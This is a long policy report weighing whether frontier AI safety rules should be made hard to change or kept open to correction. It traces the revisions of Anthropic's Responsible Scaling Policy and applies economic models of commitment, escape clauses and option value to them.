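# Locking in safety rules for frontier AI: stability against the ability to correct errors

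## What it means to lock in a safety rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Most of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such policies in 2023, lists twelve of these frameworks. Much of a framework consists of deployment rules, which set when, to whom and with what safeguards the company may release a model or use it internally. A company can rewrite these rules, and it has most reason to do so when they start to work against its interests. Some people therefore want to make the rules hard to change. Others answer that AI changes too quickly for a rule written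 this year to still be right next year.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework called a Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind. Such a promise is easy to keep while the safeguards keep up. If they fell behind, a pause of half a year could make the company lose its place at the front and the customers that go with it, since leading American developers are often only a few months apart, by an estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Managers who meant the promise when they made it would then rather not keep it, even though the model was no less dangerous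 than they had feared. Economists use the term time inconsistency for cases where the rule that is best to announce today is no longer the one its author wants to follow when the time comes.

In a second version of the story, the managers have learned that a lone pause would protect nobody, because less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and it makes this argument in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If the argument is right, holding a company to such a pledge does harm. To an outsider, both versions look much the same, because in each a company under commercial pressure loosens a safety rule and gives reasons.

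### Two reasons for changing a rule

Pressured change means weakening a sound safety rule because keeping it now goes against the interests of those in charge. Warranted correction means loosening or tightening a rule because evidence shows that it is mistaken.

Both definitions depend on the reasons for changing a rule, which are hard to observe. Anthropic's original policy called for a round of model evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to its public version log (Anthropic, 2026). This may well have been a sensible correction, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient might have made the same change. Expense makes the reasons even harder to judge, because mistaken rules are usually expensive to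 keep too. Managers who feel the expense look for a mistake in the rule, and sometimes they find a real one.

Many rules in safety frameworks are if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, or we stop". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025, for example, allowed the company to deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were already in place. The "if" needs a test that somebody can run. A rule is misspecified when that test no longer tracks the danger the rule was meant to catch.

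Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs that a model could copy and adapt itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later the company reduced that trigger to a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that capabilities at the level it first chose did not require those safeguards. A trigger can also fail to go off while a danger grows. In the same revision, Anthropic said it would no longer rely on tests fixed in advance because they could either require unnecessary safeguards or miss a danger.

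A lock is anything that makes a rule difficult, slow or impossible to change, such as a voting threshold, a financial penalty, or a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. If a company's charter requires nine of its ten directors to approve any change to its safety framework, the board needs nine votes whether it wants to drop a sound rule for the sake of revenue or has just learned that the rule is useless or far too weak. The lock blocks both pressured changes and warranted corrections unless it depends on something tied to the reason for the change, such as new evidence or the judgement of someone who gains nothing from the outcome.

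An escape clause lets a safety rule lapse for a time under stated conditions. METR's 2023 proposal included one, which Holden Karnofsky reproduces in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). It would allow a developer to continue building stronger models if the developer believed that the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. This disclosure requirement would do the most to deter companies that only want revenue, since they would be unlikely to want to make that announcement. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later joined Anthropic, now thinks the wording relied too heavily on tests revealing a clear line between safe and unsafe. He expects a long grey zone in which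 nobody can make a convincing case either way.

People can also agree on the facts of a revision and still disagree about what kind of change it was. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes it mainly as learning from design flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. He adds that withdrawing a promise reduces trust even when the promise was a mistake.

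### Who can change a rule, and how fast

Companies, legislatures or groups of states can make rules for frontier AI, and the number of people who must agree to a change grows in that order.

All twelve frameworks on METR's list allow for revision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, whereas the 2025 version required it to publish beforehand. OpenAI sends proposed changes through an internal Safety Advisory Group and reviews its framework at least once a year. Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them. Magic, a smaller developer, needs its board's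 approval to raise its danger thresholds and takes advice from outside experts first. None of these four procedures requires consent from a regulator or anyone else who might bear the risk.

Revisions can also be quick. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first lasted almost thirteen months, but in the spring and summer of 2026 new versions came 27 to 43 days apart. The company described several of these revisions as clarifications or minor changes.

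A statute is slower to change. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and to alter that requirement the legislature must pass another bill through both houses and send it to the governor. In a June 2026 essay, covered by Axios in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei complained that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly while AI advances at lightning pace. Senate Bill 53 requires developers to set and describe thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose what those thresholds are. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate compliance document, and Anthropic (2026) called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing the third version.

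Lawmakers and advocates had some reason to leave the content of the rules undecided. Amodei recalls that AI's more radical effects had not yet appeared and that nobody knew quite what form they would take, so good rules were hard to design even where there was the will to make them. Many safety advocates, including his own company, instead asked for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws.

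A legislature can also allow delegated updates, which are faster changes to a law's details that an agency or expert body makes without new legislation. The European Union has similar but softer instruments. To amend its AI Act, the Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a new text. Guidelines from the European Commission and a Code of Practice, which developers may sign to demonstrate compliance, supplement the Act. Neither is binding, as LawAI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but the Commission is the sole enforcer of these provisions and has announced that it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation. A change in the guidelines can therefore alter what companies do without any change to the statute.

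Treaties are the slowest to change. Member states must agree on an amendment, many must then ratify it at home, and a state that refuses ordinarily stays bound only by the old text. Leaving can be much quicker than amending. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. For frontier AI, international rules are still mostly proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei urged the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety. The progress he could cite was a step towards an incident-reporting hotline and some encouragement of further cooperation.

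### What "freezing" can mean

People who talk about freezing AI or its rules may mean fixing the text of a rule, fixing what companies may deploy, or halting development.

AI technology can keep changing while the text of a safety rule stays fixed. Under a rule of "no release without safeguard Y", a company may release a new model every month as long as each one has the safeguard. The way a rule is applied can also change, because someone must still decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's older policy, that decision could have forced the company to stop, and Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable calls as a result, but he does think the pressure was bad for its judgement.

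A freeze on deployment blocks new models, or new uses of existing ones, but training may continue. A halt to development stops training as well. OpenAI's framework has a separate threshold for each. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical" capability, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and six contained both.

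News reports often confuse a pause in releasing models with a delay in training them. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes a pause in the general release of new advanced models from a delay in the early training of the next one, from November to January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, treats the training delay as a pause in release. In neither account did a lock force the company to slow down. Amodei called the delay proactive, and since April the company's policy had stated explicitly that it may pause whenever it sees fit. A company that pauses by choice can also choose to resume. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the news, so investors do not always react badly at first when a company pauses, although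 one morning's trading after a six-week delay is poor evidence of how they would react to a long one.

There are also many options between carrying on as before and stopping. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace. Among other things, he proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next; Anthropic will try a 14-day version. This report classes that as a deployment rule because it governs use inside the company, although its purpose is to slow development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's roadmap of October 2026 treats the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on particular models.

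### A lax rule can be locked too

How strict a rule is does not determine how hard it is to change. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was strict, since it called for a halt to training, and many readers took this to mean that it was locked in. But the company could always revise it through its ordinary procedure.

A lenient rule can also be locked in. In 2025 some members of Congress wanted a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The freeze would have demanded very little of AI companies, and a state that discovered a new danger in the third year could not have passed a law against it. Amodei opposed the plan, and a press report took its headline, *In 10 years, all bets are off*, from his objection. Critics raised a similar complaint in 2026 about a draft federal bill that Anthropic itself had shared with Congress. They said the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law while making it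 very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model, a criticism thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei answered the critics at length, and the bill also contained provisions that they liked.

Some locks work in only one direction or for a limited time. A ratchet is a rule that is easy to tighten but hard to loosen. This helps prevent people from weakening the rule under pressure, but it can also preserve a rule that was too strict from the start. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, so inaction removes the rule instead of preserving it. This can remove a bad rule, but a sound one may also lapse if the people who must renew it have come under pressure.

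Karnofsky put the aim most compactly when he wrote that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" and "not hard to change all policies for any reason". He was defending a revision he had led, which removed a demanding commitment, so his use of the principle deserves some scrutiny. His critics could use the principle equally well. Applying it requires someone to judge whether the policy is good and the reason for changing it is bad, and under most safety frameworks that person works for the company that wants the change.

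## Why rule-makers abandon sound rules, and when binding them pays

Managers can drop a sound safety rule without being greedy or short-sighted. Similarly, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even a government whose policymakers are not "stupid or evil" will often do worse, by its own standards, if it makes the best available decision at every moment than if it follows a rule.

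### How a good plan stops looking good

Suppose it would be best for a country if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but if houses are built there, it is best to protect them with dams. The government announces that it will build no dams. Anyone who believed this would build elsewhere, but people can see that once the houses are up, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. It made a sensible choice at each step but still ended up with houses and dams it didn't want. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented both.

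Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would get fewer inventions afterwards.

Kydland and Prescott set this out for two periods. Call the government's policies π1 and π2, and what people do x1 and x2. People choose x1 partly by what they expect π2 to be. When the second period arrives, x1 lies in the past, and a government that wants to maximise social welfare S will choose π2 so that

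∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) = 0.

The best plan, seen from the first period, satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂π2 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂π2) + (∂x1/∂π2)[∂S/∂x1 + (∂S/∂x2)(∂x2/∂x1)] = 0.

The added term is the effect that π2 had on people's earlier conduct because they expected it. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses that people don't build if they don't expect dams. The two conditions agree only when this term is zero, either because earlier conduct didn't depend on the later policy or because that conduct didn't affect welfare.

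On this account, a binding promise is worthwhile only if someone acts on it before the time comes to keep it. For an AI company, that might be a rival deciding whether to pause as well, or a legislature that leaves a danger alone because the companies have promised to deal with it. Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that others had relied on Anthropic's promises is about this kind of reliance.

As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott suggested keeping rules simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and making them slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Under the same delay, Anthropic would still be following its October 2024 policy in December 2026.

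Whether that would be good depends on how quickly rules go wrong, which Kydland and Prescott's central argument does not address. It assumes that everyone agrees on what society wants and that policymakers know the size and timing of their actions' effects. Neither is true of frontier AI. But Kydland and Prescott did not think ignorance justified discretion. They preferred constant tax rates and steady growth in the money supply to active management until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle. A steady policy is harder to define for AI, because a fixed test can become stricter or laxer in effect as models rapidly change.

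### A pause that depends on a rival

A hypothetical developer has promised to pause training if its safeguards fall behind. In imaginary numbers, pausing sets it back 8 units. Its pause averts harm worth 12 units if its rival also pauses, but only 5 if the rival carries on and soon releases something equally dangerous. The net value of pausing is therefore 12 − 8 = 4 if the rival pauses and 5 − 8 = −3 if it doesn't. When the time comes, the developer will keep its promise only if its rival pauses too.

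If the lock doesn't affect the rival's decision, it can only do harm. The developer would keep its promise anyway if the rival paused, so the lock matters only when the rival carries on. In that case, the lock forces the developer to pause, leaving the developer worse off by 3.

The rival may, however, be afraid of pausing alone. It cannot see the developer's accounts and may suspect that a pause would really cost the developer 13, in which case the developer would break its promise even if the rival paused too. Suppose the probability that the rival pauses is 0.2 if the promise is unbound and 0.8 if it is bound. The developer's expected gain is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 without the lock and 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 with it. But if the lock raised the probability only to 0.5, the expected gain would be 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and the developer would do better without the lock. These sums count only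 what the developer's own pause adds. The rival's pause also averts harm, so the sums understate the value of a lock that brings about that pause.

A binding promise to pause only if the rival does would be better still. If it persuades the rival just as well, it is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, because the developer loses nothing when the rival carries on. But each company must be able to check whether the other has stopped, and if each waits for the other to stop first, neither will.

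Anthropic argued in 2026 that a lone pause would protect nobody, which amounts to saying that the 5 is actually close to zero. Showing that a binding pledge would also have been pointless requires showing that no pledge could have changed what Anthropic's rivals did. That is harder to establish, because it depends on what they would have done if they had believed the pledge.

So far the developer has counted all the harm that its pause averts. A company that counted only half of it would value a matched pause at 6 − 8 = −2 and drop the promise, even though the pause would have brought the public a net gain of 4. That is a pressured change, and a lock would help even if no rival were watching. Dropping the unmatched promise looks more like a warranted correction, since that pause costs more than the harm it averts, even when all the harm is counted.

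A slightly different assumption also changes the result. Suppose 12 is the harm that both pauses avert together, while either pause alone averts 5. A developer whose rival has paused would then avert only 7 more by joining, but would lose 8. Each developer would like the other to pause alone, and both would need a lock to keep a bargain that leaves each better off.

### What a lock gains and what it costs

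A lock that works on the rule itself, whatever rivals do, involves a simpler trade-off. The following model is an illustration with imaginary numbers. Each year, pressure to drop a sound rule arises with probability q, and dropping the rule costs D. The rule proves mistaken with probability p, and keeping it costs E. A lock of strength s, between 0 and 1, blocks a share s of the pressured changes. It also blocks a share r × s of the warranted corrections, where r measures how badly the lock fails to tell the two apart. At r = 1 it blocks both equally, and at r = 0 every warranted correction gets through. The expected loss in a year is

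L(s) = q(1 − s)D + r p s E.

Increasing s removes some of the loss qD but adds some of the loss r p E, so the lock is worthwhile only if qD is greater than r p E. If q = 0.3, D = 10 and E = 5, then qD is 3 and the losses are as follows.

| Chance that the rule is mistaken (p) | Failure to discriminate (r) | No lock (s = 0) | Half-strength lock (s = 0.5) | Full lock (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
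| 0.4 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When the rule is fairly reliable (p = 0.4), even an indiscriminate lock (r = 1) is better than none. Doubling the strength of a half-strength indiscriminate lock reduces the loss from 2.5 to 2.0, while lowering r to 0.25 instead reduces it to 1.75. When the rule is likely to be mistaken (p = 0.8), strengthening an indiscriminate lock increases the loss, so no strength s beats having no lock. A lock becomes worthwhile once r falls below 0.75. For people arguing about how firmly to lock a rule, r may therefore matter more than s.

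Lowering r usually means letting someone judge the reasons for a change, and that person can err or be pressured. A review panel might block only a quarter of warranted corrections but also accept half of the bad excuses. At p = 0.4 the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0, no better than under a full indiscriminate lock. At p = 0.8 it is 2.5, lower than with either that lock or no lock, so a mediocre judge is more useful when the rules are bad.

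Suppose that dropping the rule also brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unrecoverable loss of 100,000. This adds 100 to D, so qD becomes 33 and the lock is worthwhile at any value of p or r. But a mistaken rule may be too lax, and then keeping it could bring the same danger. Adding 100 to E as well makes pE equal to 42 at p = 0.4, and an indiscriminate lock is no longer worthwhile. So large stakes do not by themselves favour a lock. The model also adds up losses as if there were always another year, but after an unrecoverable loss nobody can go on to correct the rule.

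The formula also does not allow for disagreement about which changes are warranted. Measuring r would require sorting past revisions into good and bad ones, and Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could not agree on whether one revision was good or bad. Nor can p be determined from the fact that Anthropic produced nine versions in under three years. It would be close to 1 if every revision fixed a real mistake, but much lower if most were clarifications or concessions to pressure.

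Locks also affect which rules people write. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the cost of going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong ones. A company that expects to be stuck with its safety framework has the same reason to write a weak one. The model omits this effect because it keeps the rule the same however strong the lock becomes.

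### A stricter guardian and a costly override

A government can hand a decision to someone who cares more about the neglected goal, instead of locking the text of a rule. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, asked how much stricter on inflation than society a central banker should be. A central bank is tempted to create more inflation than people expect, because the surprise lowers unemployment for a while. Once people expect this, the country gets higher inflation without lower unemployment. A banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does is less tempted, but also does too little for employment when a large shock hits the economy. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

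The standard model that Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, use makes the trade-off visible. Inflation comes out as

K/a − u/(1 + a),

where a is the weight on inflation, K is how far the bank would like to push output above its natural level, and u is the shock. With K = 1 and a = 2, inflation averages 0.5 per cent, and the bank offsets a third of each shock. A stricter banker with a = 4 halves average inflation to 0.25 per cent but offsets only a fifth of each shock. As a grows without limit, average inflation goes to zero, and so does the help.

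The AI counterpart of Rogoff's central banker would be a safety officer or regulator who worries about AI harm more than a company's board does. Rogoff's result depends on the government finding someone with the right leanings and then leaving that person alone, but a board that appoints its own safety officer can usually replace the officer when strictness becomes expensive. A central banker can also adjust policy in small steps, while a safety officer must often decide whether to release a model at all.

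Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, which Haubrich and Ritter class among the escape-clause models, starts from the same strict banker but lets the government dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty deters the government. When a shock is so large that the government would accept the penalty, the banker gives way first. Inflation stays low on average, and the economy still gets help in extreme conditions. New Zealand's central bank law, which Haubrich and Ritter cite, gives the Treasury this kind of override.

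When overriding a rule carries a penalty, a rule-maker will override it only if keeping the rule would hurt them more than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 8. A government that would lose 3 by keeping the rule will keep it, and one that would lose 20 will override it. This works for monetary policy because a very large shock is usually a good reason to change course. In frontier AI, the greatest pressure may come from a rival's successful product, and a company that would lose 20 in market position would accept the penalty as readily as one that had found a serious mistake in its rule. The disclosure required by METR's early escape clause would have distinguished better between these two cases.

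The gold standard avoided this problem because governments suspended it in wars and financial panics, which anyone could check. The United States, for example, suspended it for the Civil War and passed a law in 1875 to return to gold by 1879. Some economists count such suspensions as part of the rule because people could verify the emergency. Haubrich and Ritter prefer to describe governments as leaving the rule and later returning to it. On either reading, the public could tell a real emergency from an excuse, but no equally plain event would show that an AI danger threshold had been set in the wrong place.

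### A floor with discretion above it

Another possibility is to forbid the worst choices and leave the rest open. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out when this is the best anyone can do. Their model concerns a person who decides today how much freedom to have over tomorrow's spending. Tomorrow, that person will value spending c and savings k at

θU(c) + βW(k),

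where U and W are the satisfaction from spending and saving, and θ is how much the person needs the money that day. The factor β, between 0 and 1, stands for temptation, and the lower it is, the stronger the temptation. Today's plans would leave it out. Only the person will ever know θ. If an outsider could verify θ, the person could sign a contract that depended on it, and there would be no need to give up any flexibility to resist temptation.

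Without verification, the best arrangement is often a minimum level of savings with freedom to choose above it. A tempted person with need θ behaves like an untempted person with need θ/β. If β is 0.8 and the greatest possible need is 1.5, then anyone with a need above 1.2 will want to spend more than even the neediest person should. Letting these people choose different amounts gains nothing, so the rule holds them all to the same minimum, which rises as temptation grows.

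Amador and colleagues show that a simple floor is optimal if and only if the spread of needs meets a condition. For needs θ below the point at which the floor begins to bind, with density f, θf′(θ)/f(θ) must stay above −(2 − β)/(1 − β). For β = 0.8 the limit is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6 per cent when need rises by 1 per cent. Almost any distribution satisfies this when temptation is weak. When the condition fails, it can be better to also forbid some choices above the floor.

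In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two other results in the original paper. They showed that the best arrangement sometimes makes those who claim the greatest need give up resources that benefit no one. This penalty for claiming an emergency makes the floor more like Lohmann's override, which also carries a penalty.

Amador and colleagues apply their result to governments that tend to overspend, where the floor on saving becomes a cap on spending. For AI, the floor would be a minimum set of safeguards that developers may exceed but not go below. A floor suits cases where the temptation is always to do too little, as it mostly is when commercial pressure affects safety. But a dollar saved has the same use in any year, while a safeguard that stopped misuse of last year's models may do nothing for this year's. If the floor requires the wrong safeguards,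 a developer can meet it in full and still leave the public unprotected.

A fixed floor is also harder to justify over time. When Amador and colleagues extended their result to many periods, they assumed that each period's need was independent of the one before. Halac and Yared dropped this assumption for government budgets, because economic shocks tend to last. AI capabilities also last, and they accumulate, so what developers learn this year should change next year's floor, which is impossible if nobody can move it.

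### Keeping options open

The case for caution in environmental economics rests on what people may learn later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers activities that do lasting damage of uncertain size, such as developing a wilderness. It concludes that an efficient policy will generally restrict such activities somewhat, even if no one dislikes risk.

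For example, suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the valley it floods will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. Flooding the valley loses 8 on average, so building now has an expected gain of 2. If the government instead waits until it knows the valley's value, it will build only if the valley is worth nothing, and gain 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 3 more than building now, less any loss from the delay. Economists call this extra amount quasi-option value.

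A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. The argument for keeping options open therefore supports waiting before such a release if better tests are on the way. But a permanent ban would also remove an option, because nobody could lift it even if the danger proved small.

Researchers have studied both kinds of irreversibility together in the case of pollution. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, examined the tension between emitting less to avoid permanent damage and investing less in pollution controls that might turn out to be wasted. Saphores and Carr found that neither consideration automatically outweighs the other when uncertainty is small, but that society should cut emissions at once when uncertainty is large enough. This result may lend some support to early limits on AI, but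 it comes from a model of a pollutant that accumulates, and AI risk may not accumulate in the same way.

A government can gain by keeping the option to commit to a rule later. Haubrich and Ritter treat commitment as an irreversible investment and ask when a government should make it. In their numerical example, a zero-inflation rule beats discretion on average, but a government that can commit later does better to wait in about 30 per cent of years, those in which a large shock makes flexibility useful. Increasing the variance of the shocks by a tenth raised that share to about 35 per cent.

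They then let the government abandon the rule after adopting it, at a cost, and found that the same reasoning protects rules already in force. A government that has committed to a rule will tolerate some bad years, because if it leaves, it must bear the cost of committing again to return. Uncertainty therefore favours whatever is already in place. An AI company can cite uncertainty as a reason to delay adopting a binding rule, and its regulator can cite it as a reason to keep the rule once it is adopted.

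In the main version of Haubrich and Ritter's model, waiting a year means only a year of somewhat worse policy, and the next year's shock doesn't depend on this year's. But a legislature that waits a year to regulate AI may face more capable models and companies with more to lose from regulation. Haubrich and Ritter consider truly irrevocable commitments by governments "almost impossible to imagine", but some harms are permanent. The option-value argument is therefore somewhat stronger against irreversible releases than against ordinary laws, although a law that takes ten years to repeal may do much of the damage of a permanent one.

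Waiting is valuable only if it brings knowledge. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In the dam example, the government learns what the valley is worth without building anything. Developers learn about dangerous capabilities partly by training and testing stronger models, so a halt to training could delay the evidence that people were waiting for. Research on safeguards and existing models can continue during a pause, and the value of the pause depends largely on how much people can learn from that research.

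## How company safety commitments changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic explains most changes to its policy in a public version log, so outsiders can follow in some detail what happened to its original promise.

### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put a level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the exceptions to this promise grew. At first the only exception was for an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not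 have qualified.

Version 2 (October 2024) widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Since leading developers are often only a few months apart, this condition could be met through ordinary competition. The pledge therefore already depended on rivals' conduct sixteen months before Anthropic gave it up. But the exception was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

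Other revisions replaced precise requirements with general ones. The first policy gave figures for the computing power testers should spend drawing out a model's abilities (1 per cent) and the margin to leave before a danger threshold (sixfold). Version 2 dropped both figures. According to the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), new research could make such specifics outdated, and the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how much margin was enough. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic had built models at the level below.

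The revision of May 2025 is harder to judge. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in the same month, so it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. Its stated reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, than through theft by one of a few employees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky adds that some colleagues had understood the standard to cover technical staff with authorised access to the model, which he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. These explanations may both be true. Anthropic's stated reason would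 justify the change even if the stricter standard had been easy to meet. But the difficulty of meeting that standard in time would have created pressure to narrow it even if theft by insiders had been a real danger.

### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the entire industry should do. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. At its next level, the earlier policy called for security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, but version 3.0 only recommends this to the industry. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company would make a written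 case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

They describe the change as a shift in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

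An appendix sets out two cases in which Anthropic would still have to delay. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can also make a strong safety argument. One careless competitor is therefore enough to remove this second duty under version 3, just as one was enough to let Anthropic lower its safeguards under version 2.

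The new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that it uses only internally. In the report, the company must state whether the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway. This resembles the disclosure in METR's proposed escape clause, except that the admission is part of a regular report and does not suspend a stricter rule.

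Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It can change these goals, but says it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it has failed to meet them.

A revision of 29 April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, the most recent known, took effect on 8 July 2026.

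### What the old rule achieved inside the company

Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky believes this would not have happened without something very much like the old policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Besides developing the filters, the company needed engineers to build them into its products and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. The policy gave them a shared goal that the leadership publicly backed, and an officer who could follow up on it. Karnofsky is less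 sure that this goal deserved so much effort.

He thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire more people and build more for security, but also to concentrate on a few measures against model theft, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. He worries that ordinary security work suffered.

Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next safety level within two years, and staff generally understood that it would require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company seemed to have a choice between projects that were unlikely to succeed and would probably waste resources, and gradual improvements made in the hope that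 the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded from this that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

He also complains that the pause rule put pressure on risk assessments. This is uncomfortable for a company insider to admit, which makes it more credible. But the problem had more than one possible remedy. Anthropic could have kept the pause rule and let somebody outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead, it dropped most of the rule and kept the decision inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, another critic took the admission as a sign that self-governance was failing, because such a policy depends on the company being able to trust its own measurements.

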